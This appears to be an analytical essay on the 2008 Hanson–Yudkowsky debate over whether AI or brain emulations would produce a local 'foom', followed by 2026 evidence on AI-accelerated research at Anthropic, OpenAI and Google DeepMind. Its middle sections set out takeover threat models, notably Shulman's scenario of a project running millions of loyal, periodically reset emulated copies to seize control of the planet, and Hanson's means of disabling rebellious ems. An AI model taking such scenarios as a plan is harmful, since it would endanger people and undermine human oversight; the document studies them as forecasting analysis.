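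Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation, and he fitted it into the theory through a chain of effects in which better crops produced a surplus, the surplus supported cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing. In November he added that growth in numbers was a poor measure of progress in design. A new kind of wolf might use 10 percent more energy each day and be 20 percent better at hunting. It would replace the old kind, but because the supply of rabbits is limited, there would be fewer wolves. A better design can therefore leave a population's size unchanged or even reduce it.

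The wolf example is a fair reply to the fossil evidence, but it makes the theory harder to test. If changes to the optimising process do not show up as faster growth, then past growth can neither refute nor support the theory. Hanson made this point in a comment, asking why we should worry that a meta-level change would speed up growth in future if past speed-ups had nothing to do with such changes.

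Yudkowsky gave his best answer later in the month. He said he did not believe that an innovation matters in proportion to how "meta" it is, and he acknowledged that some ordinary innovations had been huge. His thesis was more that if history looks like this without recursion, we should imagine what will happen with recursion. Hanson agreed that innovations in the process of innovating might be bigger than most, but thought an innovation's size also depended on many other things.

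### A race to copy a brain

Hanson set out his own scenario in "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008. He assumed that the first machines as capable as people would be brain emulations, which he at first called "bots" and later, by agreement with Yudkowsky, "ems". Engineers making an em need good scans of the brain and good models of its cells, but need not understand how the brain thinks.

A few months earlier, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson had explained why this would speed up the whole economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an innovation that multiplies workers would affect the whole economy at once, whereas even a spectacular improvement in manufacturing would affect only a small share of output. Firms could copy trained workers as fast as they could build computers, instead of waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. Since computers get cheaper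 much faster than the economy grows, workers would get cheaper at that pace too. As more people and firms used computers, they would also find ways to improve them more quickly. Hanson stressed that the forecast required only machines that matched people at most mental tasks, not machines that were any smarter.

In "Emulations Go Foom," Hanson argued that the exclusive right to make an em that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even so, he thought no one could persuade investors to risk a trillion dollars on a project with a 1 percent chance of success, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. Once the price of an attempt fell below a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others could learn from their mistakes.

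Hanson expected that one project would eventually produce a clearly sane and cooperative emulation, but he found it hard to see how it could be much more than a year ahead of its closest competitors. If there were many very different ways to emulate a brain, rivals would have to retool before they could copy the winner, but he could not imagine that many. He also expected money to pour in as soon as the news got out.

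The first em would probably be too expensive to be useful, so the leading project would next try to make it cheaper. Hanson expected a few large savings, then many small ones that would be increasingly hard to find. Once ems cost well below the wages of some profession, some project would start to sell them despite the risk of more leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. That project might not be the one that made the first em, and a third project might be the first to make ems really cheap. Customers and regulators could take months or years to adapt.

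By the end of this process the winners might be rich enough to make Bill Gates look like "a tribal chief proud of having more feathers in his cap". A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once had. But without a strong world government or powerful cartel, Hanson could not see how anyone would take over the world. He expected the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate, as it had after farming and industry. He argued that humans had gained a vast lead over other animals because innovations could hardly leak from one species to another, while "leaky farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads".

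How much a one-year lead matters depends on when fast growth starts. The lead is modest in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but it amounts to a factor of about four thousand if the leader's own capacity already doubles every month. In Hanson's scenario the lead stays modest because the leader's brain emulation is too expensive to put to work that year, and growth takes off only after several firms are selling emulations. If the leader could start its own fast growth during that year, its lead would be decisive.

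### A cartel of loyal copies

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts during the debate, argued in comments under Hanson's post that a leader could do that. A cartel of people is hard to hold together because its members have their own interests. In Shulman's scenario, the first successful project would scan a few clever people with the relevant skills and the same ideology, then run millions of copies of them, all starting with the same aims. Copying a mind, he wrote, was "an easy way to build cartels" of a size and unity never seen before.

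In his fullest version, the project belongs to a government that controls a large share of the world's computers. It scans only people of proven loyalty and tests their copies exhaustively, destroying them if necessary. It regularly resets the copies to earlier saved states so that their values do not drift with experience. Some copies watch the human population or run military robots. Others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed, and after some days the state takes control of the rest of the planet.

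Shulman expected the copies to make emulation more efficient, so his scenario includes some feedback. But they could start from an ordinary human brain and would not need to redesign their own minds. Their advantage would come mostly from numbers, speed and shared aims. If Shulman was right, locality does not require recursive self-improvement, and refuting Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI would not remove the danger of a single dominant power.

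Hanson replied that a profit-seeking project would scan people who were sane and able to earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight, or ideologues split into factions. He added that learning to modify human nature would take time. He granted that one could imagine how "an economically powerful Stalin" might run such a project, and proposed that everyone agree to avoid it.

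The remark about twins is weaker than it sounds, because twins grow up as separate people, whereas Shulman's copies would share every memory up to the moment of copying, and their owner could delete any that changed too much. Hanson's point about profit is stronger, but it holds only if profit-seeking firms stay in charge, which Shulman called "a big if". He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise the firm, since ems would drive wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance.

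When the exchange turned to war, Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that ems were no more a winner-take-all technology than most inventions that lower costs, that people would adopt them because they were profitable, and that wars were becoming rarer. Shulman answered that he did not think peace was impossible. But the ordinary reasons for not mistreating other people include being able to trade with them or tax them, and he argued that those reasons weaken once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. He wanted treaties and inspections to prevent an arms race. The historical record supports Hanson on the frequency of wars, but it comes from a world in which nearly everyone's labour was worth something.

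### Whether the leader's research would snowball

Shulman set out the economics the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can staff its own research with copies. Skilled workers are then no longer scarce, so the supply of computers limits progress.

He described this with three quantities: *s*, the research already done on emulation design, in researcher-years; *h*, the project's stock of computing hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises with *s* because research makes the software more efficient. A few thousand human researchers had been enough to get the project this far. With a large part of a country's server farms, the project could run many millions of copies of its best people.

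Shulman concluded that with a small stock of hardware the gains might fade, but that ten times as much could set off "an immediate explosion of improvement". In his equation, however, *h* only multiplies the rate, so ten times the hardware takes the project through the same improvements in a tenth of the time. Whether those improvements speed up or fade depends instead on how *e* responds to *s*. If doubling the research doubles the efficiency, growth is exponential. If efficiency rises more slowly than that, each doubling of the research takes longer than the last, however many computers the project has. Even without an explosion, a project that moves ten times as fast as its rivals may leave them far behind.

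Hanson thought the argument contained a basic economic mistake. An advantage in making ems brings profits, but everyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson replied by appealing to opportunity cost, the value of a thing's best alternative use. If a firm can rent out an em for a certain sum, using that em for its own research costs the firm that sum, however little the em cost to make. Yudkowsky said the firm still got its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if buying from oneself were such a bargain, firms would all join huge cooperatives, whereas conglomerates tend to do worse than the smaller firms they could be split into.

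The principle of opportunity cost is correct, but it assumes that the firm can rent out its ems safely, and Shulman argued that it could not. A firm that sold its technology would probably lose sole control of the design and most of its value, so it might do better to keep its ems in-house and improve them for a while. James Miller, another guest contributor, noted that a rival with a worse design could still borrow as much as it liked if lenders expected it to profit in the end. Shulman agreed, provided that courts could still enforce contracts, but pointed out that a firm that had won outright could ignore its creditors.

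So the dispute came back to how quickly a design would leak. If it leaks within months despite its owner's efforts, Hanson's market of rival em-makers follows and the leader gains little by holding back. If the owner can keep it secret long enough to run millions of researchers on it, the snowballing advantage Shulman described can begin. Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Hanson said he had never denied this and had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees. Almost any human project would meet that standard, and neither man estimated how many months of secrecy a takeover would need.

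### Obedience

Shulman's next post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. In a competitive market, owners would copy the most productive ems until their wages barely covered the cost of the hardware they ran on. Suppose that Google's servers hold millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all experts in one programming language. If a new language replaces it and copies of another programmer, Bob, do the work for less, the Alices can no longer pay their rent. Shulman asked whether millions of people who were about to die would accept it without resisting, especially when most other ems could expect the same.

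If ems would not accept this, capital owners could hardly keep their property, and the peaceful, prosperous economy of Hanson's scenario would collapse. If ems were obedient enough to accept it, someone could also build an obedient army of them and use it to take over the world.

Hanson rejected both halves of the dilemma in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He wrote that many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old, and that most of these societies were not totalitarian. He also argued that owners could prevent revolts by fairly ordinary means. They could fit bodies with devices that disabled them when payment stopped, or choose ems with no history of rebellion, even in simulated tests. They could train copies of the same mind in different skills so that the copies did not all become obsolete at once. They might also offer a cheap, slow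 retirement in virtual reality. He did not think any of this would lead to a single world government.

Shulman accepted that such methods could sustain many kinds of society. He then asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to take control, and said he did not see why the chance should be below 1 percent. Hanson gave no number. His 18 November estimate of about 1 percent concerned a single hand-coded AI and did not cover emulations. He said that the ability to repossess a body or check a work history was far from enough to produce a totalitarian regime, and that Shulman would have to show how one would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several posts to explain it.

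Hanson was right that controlling individual workers does not amount to controlling the world, and his methods for preventing revolts would work as well for a thousand separate owners as for one. But that answers Shulman only if there are a thousand owners at the time. A project that had the only cheap ems for six months could use the same methods before anyone else could.

### A foom without a winner

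Yudkowsky had at first called the ems in Hanson's scenario "nonrecursive". They were "just people in silicon instead of carbon", he wrote, and a world full of them would be more of the same, only faster. In his theory, the human brain would still be the protected level, running on faster hardware. The scenario therefore lacked what he would call an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky had second thoughts in the same comment. Hanson expected engineers to make emulations (ems) cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make the software a thousand times cheaper to run without driving the ems insane would understand it well enough to upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary, so much of the saving would come from leaving out the excess detail. If so, ems could become very cheap while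 remaining ordinary people. They could still speed up the design of the computers they ran on, a kind of feedback that Yudkowsky did not address in his first reaction.

Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" used "foom" for something quite unlike what Yudkowsky meant by it. Three days earlier, in "AI Go Foom", the word had meant a single computer taking over the world within days. In "Emulations Go Foom", the whole economy takes off, perhaps doubling every few weeks, and the leading firm is hardly more than a year ahead of the next. This growth is fast but not local. It would not count as a foom by the definition Yudkowsky gave on 1 December, since no one system ends up far above everything else.

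Neither man remarked on this, though they came close at the end of the comments. "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity," Yudkowsky wrote. Hanson agreed, and said the vast majority of fooms might then be slow and give no reason to worry about friendliness, so anyone who thought a particular foom was an exception needed a positive argument. Both attributed to slowness what was really a result of sharing. An economy that doubles every two weeks is fast by any ordinary standard, but it can still be an investment opportunity if outsiders can buy shares in it.

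## Researchers running on their own chips: what feedback does to growth

In early December 2008, Yudkowsky used a world of brain emulations to show how feedback changes a growth curve, although he had earlier called such a world more of the same, only faster. His example leaves out smarter minds and secret projects, so it almost isolates the feedback claim.

### Bonds and neutrons

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky expressed his comparison with a bond in equations. If the owner spends the interest, it adds up to *y* = *m* × *t* after *t* years, where *m* is the yearly payment. If the owner reinvests it, growth follows d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*, where *m* is now the interest rate, and the solution is the exponential *y* = e^(*m* × *t*).

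He generalized this by replacing a process whose output depends on time, *y* = *f*(*t*), with one whose rate of growth depends on the output so far, d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). He did not believe that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. They were his reason for doubting that past trends would continue, because the future would contain a new feedback loop.

Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend agrees to buy a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks he is using the power of recursion. But the bond raises his annual income only once, so his total earnings after *t* years go from $100,000 × *t* to just $100,500 × *t*.

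Yudkowsky tests for a real feedback loop by imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. If the friend buys exactly $100 of bonds every year whatever he earns, the windfall makes no long-term difference. If he invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income and therefore his later investments. The friend also offers to invest 0.1 percent of all his earnings, which Yudkowsky accepts as a real but extremely weak loop. At 5 percent interest, the friend's income would take about 14,000 years to double.

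Yudkowsky also returned to *k*, the ratio he had borrowed from nuclear chain reactions, and compared a value of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, a million neutrons would become about 2,500 in the first case and about 400 million in the second. A tiny change in a smooth process can therefore determine whether it dies out or grows without limit.

However, passing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast, because *k* doesn't include how long a round takes. When *k* is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which takes very little time in a reactor. If each round of an AI's self-improvement took a day, the same *k* would double its ability about every three years.

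### Closing the chain

Yudkowsky expected an AI's feedback loop to be strong because the AI would work on the algorithms it thinks with. When it writes a chess program, it uses its knowledge and ways of thinking but doesn't change them. Designing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories is similar work, but the AI can then replace its own memory algorithm with the new one and do all its later work with a better memory.

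Such an AI would have no level protected from its own improvements. Yudkowsky read the historical record as showing that constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, and that brains, while staying constant themselves, had then improved technology exponentially or a little faster. A self-improving AI would instead apply its work to its own intelligence, and so become better at making further improvements.

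Yudkowsky condensed the argument into a slogan for a T-shirt, writing that Moore's law is exponential now and that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers did the research. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky treated it as a doubling of computer speed every eighteen months, but a commenter pointed out that more transistors do not automatically make a computer faster.

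### Using computers and running on them

Another commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's law already contained the loop, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered with his windfall test. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't learn how to make them. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case. The next doubling might take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen, because Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing.

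Yudkowsky admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Intel. A commenter objected that engineers have to simulate a modern chip before making it, and could not do so on 1998 machines. Yudkowsky thought they could do it with large clusters of old computers, but he acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem.

He then supposed that the engineers and everyone else on the planet, including the customers and investors, were emulations running on the chips the engineers' factories made, and that their robots sped up at the same rate as their minds. He called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and not even very interesting, because the minds get faster but not smarter.

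So far, computer speed *s* has followed a curve *s* = e^*t*, with time in suitable units. That record fits two hypotheses equally well, because people have always thought at the same speed. Chips might improve with the passing of calendar time, or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky preferred the second on grounds of cause and effect. Let *y* be the time that has passed for the researchers, so that *s* = e^*y*. When the chips run *s* times as fast, the researchers live through *s* years in each calendar year, which gives

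d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*.

Rearranging this gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*, and integrating both sides gives −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, where *C* is a constant. So *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), and the speed is *s* = 1/(*C* − *t*). As *t* approaches the date *C*, both *y* and *s* go to infinity.

A speed that doubles every eighteen months grows by a factor of e in 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. If the researchers start at today's speed, *C* is therefore about 26 months away. Yudkowsky also described the process in steps. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes eighteen months of the researchers' time but only nine on the calendar, the one after that takes four and a half, and so on, for a total of 36 months. The equation gives an earlier date because the researchers benefit from each improvement as it arrives, without waiting for a full doubling. Their first doubling takes thirteen months and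 the next takes six and a half.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could do infinite computation in finite time, and he showed how an obstacle would affect growth in the scenario. Suppose that chips in our world would stop improving for ten years after 2020. The emulations would also wait ten years by their own clocks. If they had started in 2008 and doubled their speed every eighteen months of their own time, they would be running 256 times as fast when they reached the obstacle, and the delay would last about two weeks on the calendar.

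The windfall test now gives a very different result. If someone handed these researchers chips from six doublings ahead, they would notice little except that the planets appeared to move more slowly, but their progress would be 64 times as fast by the calendar. This was Yudkowsky's example of a strong, sustained loop.

The curve he started from is a weak point. Chips improved exponentially during a period when the industry could hire more researchers and spend more money. The equation assumes that this effort keeps growing at the same rate, as measured in the researchers' own time. With a fixed staff and budget, each doubling might take them longer than the last, which would make the curve less steep.

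Yudkowsky argued in comments that week that faster chips would do at least as much as his model allowed. A firm whose research computers became a hundred times faster could run its staff a hundred times as fast, or run a hundred times as many, and would choose whichever mix worked best. He thought speed usually worked better, because adding people doesn't always finish a job sooner. Hanson accepted that a model could treat the speed and number of researchers differently, but he wanted one that began with the total quantity of labour.

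This scenario has feedback and great speed but no locality. Intel's rivals, suppliers and regulators all run on the same chips, so they speed up together. No firm gains a lead over the others, however steep the growth curve becomes. For a single firm to pull ahead, Yudkowsky would have had to add that it kept the faster chips for itself.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

Yudkowsky thought that when a long, irregular chain of causes feeds back into itself, progress should either stop or explode. A compiler improves itself once and Lenat's Eurisko stalled, but he expected a sufficiently good AI to go foom. Anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns to get through what he called the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

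A simple family of equations can test this. Let *y* be an AI's capability and suppose that d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*, where *p* measures how strongly capability speeds up further gains. If *y* starts at 1 and *p* is not 1, the solution satisfies *y*^(1−*p*) = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *t*. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential.

| *p* | Solution | Capability at *t* = 10 | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
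|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 11 | twice as long |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)^2 | 36 | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | e^*t* | about 22,000 | the same |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − *t*/10)^10 | infinite, exactly at *t* = 10 | 7 percent shorter |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | infinite, since *t* = 1 | half as long |

The row for 0.5 is a counterexample to the strict claim. If the AI starts from almost nothing, the same equation, d*y*/d*t* = √*y*, gives *y* = *t*²/4. Capability is 25 after ten units of time, 100 after twenty and 2,500 after a hundred. It keeps rising without exploding, as it does for every value of *p* from zero up to 1. A flatline would require something else, such as a limited stock of improvements that runs out.

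Yudkowsky came close to granting this when he told Hanson that "sublinear returns" would make the version with feedback slower than the original. Even then, it is slower only at first. If progress without feedback grows as √*t*, it reaches 10 after 100 units of time, while progress with feedback reaches 2,500.

Values of *p* above 1 lead to an explosion, but it may be a long way off. In the emulated civilisation, computer speed follows the equation with *p* = 2. Yudkowsky guessed that, for the real Intel, computers about a hundred times faster would cut the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. If that relation held at every speed, *p* would be about 1.012 and the explosion would come in roughly 175 years. He was surely right to call that loop weak, but it is still formally explosive because *p* is above 1.

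Yudkowsky put the claim better in a comment on "Hard Takeoff", his post of 2 December. He wrote that the whole analysis "just ends up saying" that, on a human timescale, an AI will improve either too slowly to matter or too fast to follow. By this standard, an AI that needs fifty years to carry out its current plans for improving itself has flatlined, even if it would eventually go foom.

That answers the counterexample. Growth as *t*²/4 looks flat if one unit of time is a century, and is a foom if the unit is a minute. But the claim now depends on how long improvements take, which the equations don't specify, rather than on the shape of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's first doubling could take anywhere from an hour to ten thousand years, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance that it takes between a month and twenty years is then about 30 percent, so the keyhole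 is fairly wide.

There is also a reason to expect AI to spend some time near the human pace. Yudkowsky described a young AI as a baby that would stop improving if left alone, so its programmers have to push it along. When the AI's own contributions first matter, they must be comparable to its programmers'. How long this stage lasts depends on how quickly the AI takes over the rest of the work.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against a slow climb from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and did not need to be a hundred times larger than a chimpanzee's. He concluded that evolution's blind search had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Intelligent designers might still meet diminishing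 returns where evolution had not, a possibility he called a "small conceivable loophole".

The evidence suggests that better brains were not becoming rapidly harder to find. But natural selection didn't get better at searching as brains improved, so its record can't show how much a searcher gains by improving. The loophole is also larger than Yudkowsky allowed, because designers who can see which improvements are easy will make those first and leave the hard ones for later, whereas evolution makes improvements in whatever order they turn up.

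In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", published on 3 December, Yudkowsky ruled out two outcomes that would count against his view. The first is a crude self-modifying AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. The second is an AI that programmers push somewhat beyond human level and that continues to improve smoothly without ever understanding its own workings. These predictions are more useful than the slogan because someone could observe either outcome.

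### Hanson's hockey sticks

Hanson opened "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", his reply of 4 December, by quoting the remark about the human timescale. Internet start-ups of the 1990s were notorious for sales forecasts shaped like a hockey stick, nearly flat at first and then rising steeply. Hanson imagined a firm that justifies such a forecast by examining many models of demand. In almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors would lose most of their million dollars if a slow model were right, but would soon earn billions if a fast one were. The firm concludes that it is a great investment even if a fast model has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right.

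The arithmetic is right, since a thousandth of several billion dollars is several million. But it is a mistake to assign a class of models a probability based on how much of the space of possible models it fills. Very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Hanson added that nations and species can also have very complex dynamics, yet few of them grow a thousandfold or accelerate for long. He took the lack of any sign of alien civilizations as further evidence that explosive growth is rare.

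Hanson also found many feedback loops in ordinary growth theory. A larger population has more people to invent things, and cheaper transport lets firms serve larger markets and specialise more. Tougher equipment opens up new places to farm and mine. None of these had produced a foom. The best evidence for long acceleration was human history as a whole, but he saw three sudden jumps in the growth rate there, so he thought further jumps more likely than smooth acceleration. He also expected these jumps to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information became like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

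Yudkowsky replied that most AI designs would fail to take off, just as most start-ups do, but that Microsoft and Google show that no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth. He argued that human organisations meet diminishing returns because of poor incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of managing large groups, none of which would plausibly limit a single mind. When he asked for a more fundamental reason to expect diminishing returns, Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first.

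Hanson's objection is decisive against anyone who believes in a foom only because many equations explode. It is less decisive against Yudkowsky, who also argued from evolution and gave a causal reason for thinking that self-modification was new. But Yudkowsky couldn't say how quickly an AI would use up its own easy improvements, and running out of them should be as much of a problem for one mind as for a large company.

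### Two meanings of "recursive"

The two men had also been using "recursive" in different senses. Hanson called growth recursive when one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, in a loop where each factor encourages the next. Yudkowsky defined the term more narrowly in the comments on the hockey-stick post. For him, a process becomes recursive when its final output starts to feed back into the design of whatever does the optimising near the start, as when minds make minds. Hanson thought his transport example met that definition too, because better transport lets an economy specialise more, and specialists then improve transport.

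The next day Hanson told Yudkowsky that calling emulations that research faster emulations "recursive" doesn't establish that their growth accelerates, under either of two definitions. If "recursive" means accelerating growth, calling them recursive assumes what the argument has to show. If it means a loop of growth factors, the growth may not accelerate, because some such loops don't.

Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and pointed to his recipe of replacing *y* = *F*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). Hanson asked how Engelbart could then have been "not recursive enough", since a system either has undergone the replacement or hasn't. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had lacked a strong, sustained loop. He added that recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, and that the useful question about Intel was how much its progress would change if it had far more or far less computing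 power. Hanson asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one. He did not see how to apply a definition from a very simple model to more realistic ones.

Hanson was right that the word couldn't settle the matter, but Yudkowsky's question about Intel was a good one, and it has a numerical answer. The answer is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' computers, or their AI systems, become 1 percent better. It is 1 percent for the emulated civilisation and about 0.01 percent for Yudkowsky's Intel. Neither man had real measurements, and no one had estimated the quantity they were arguing about.

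### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought have since tried to estimate it for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered a future in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the research done per day, total effort follows the equation above with *r* in place of *p*, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

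Eth and Davidson thought past efficiency gains made a value above 1 quite plausible. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central guess of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the last. At 3.6 it takes about 40 percent less, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. The range therefore allows both a rapid explosion and a rapid slowdown. The past data come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. If that supply stayed fixed, a shortage of experiments could hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

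### The pace of progress at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for outsiders to look for the effect directly. The fullest attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied its internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

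METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement behind this estimate is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on that index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

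The estimate depends on the models and methods used. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

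A faster pace is evidence of feedback only if better AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because speeding up one person's tasks doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

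Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

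This is good evidence of feedback in the broad sense that AI helps people build better AI, but it doesn't yet show what kind of curve the feedback produces. A pace that doubled once and then held steady would make the line steeper but leave it straight, like the friend's single bond. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve. One year of data after a bend in October 2025 isn't enough to tell which is happening. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

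The result also bears on "flatline or FOOM". For about a year, AI has apparently contributed about as much to AI research as people have, which is the range Yudkowsky expected an AI to miss. He could fairly answer that Anthropic's staff told METR they were using AI mainly as an assistant, and that his claim concerned systems that do the improving themselves. On that reading, people are still driving the improvement, and his claim will be tested when AI systems improve without them.

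Anthropic had set itself a threshold in advance. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August risk report placed its models below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, and said it based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had seen in current ones.

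### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, concerns the speed of progress and does not isolate the effect of feedback. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the length of task that an AI completes half the time. A horizon of one hour means that the AI has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the AI itself works on it.

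*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If that doubling rate held, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. That is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, which can occur without any help from AI.

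The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for feedback because research includes choosing what to work on. If AI speeds up only the checkable parts, the parts that need judgement take up a growing share of the time. An AI that instantly did half of all research work would at most double the pace, and one that did 90 percent could raise it tenfold.

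OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that agents at the company handle some research tasks much more reliably than others. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks they could finish alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of the time at launching them. These figures measure how much of the work AI can do, and OpenAI stressed that people remained central to the research.

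They also suggest that the length at which AI has an even chance of success on OpenAI's own research tasks is only a few hours of human work, far below METR's 27. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this kind of data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is widening. The level of METR's horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much research a company can hand over to AI. But success rates doubled in seven months, which does not suggest stagnation, and Naam's objection has less force against METR's work at Anthropic, which compared the company's pace with its own past pace.

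### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

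A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded less sure. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, by which he meant that AI helps to build its successors. The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help with every new model without making the next one arrive sooner than the old trend predicts. But the October report is based on a measured rate of progress, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure that would revise it.

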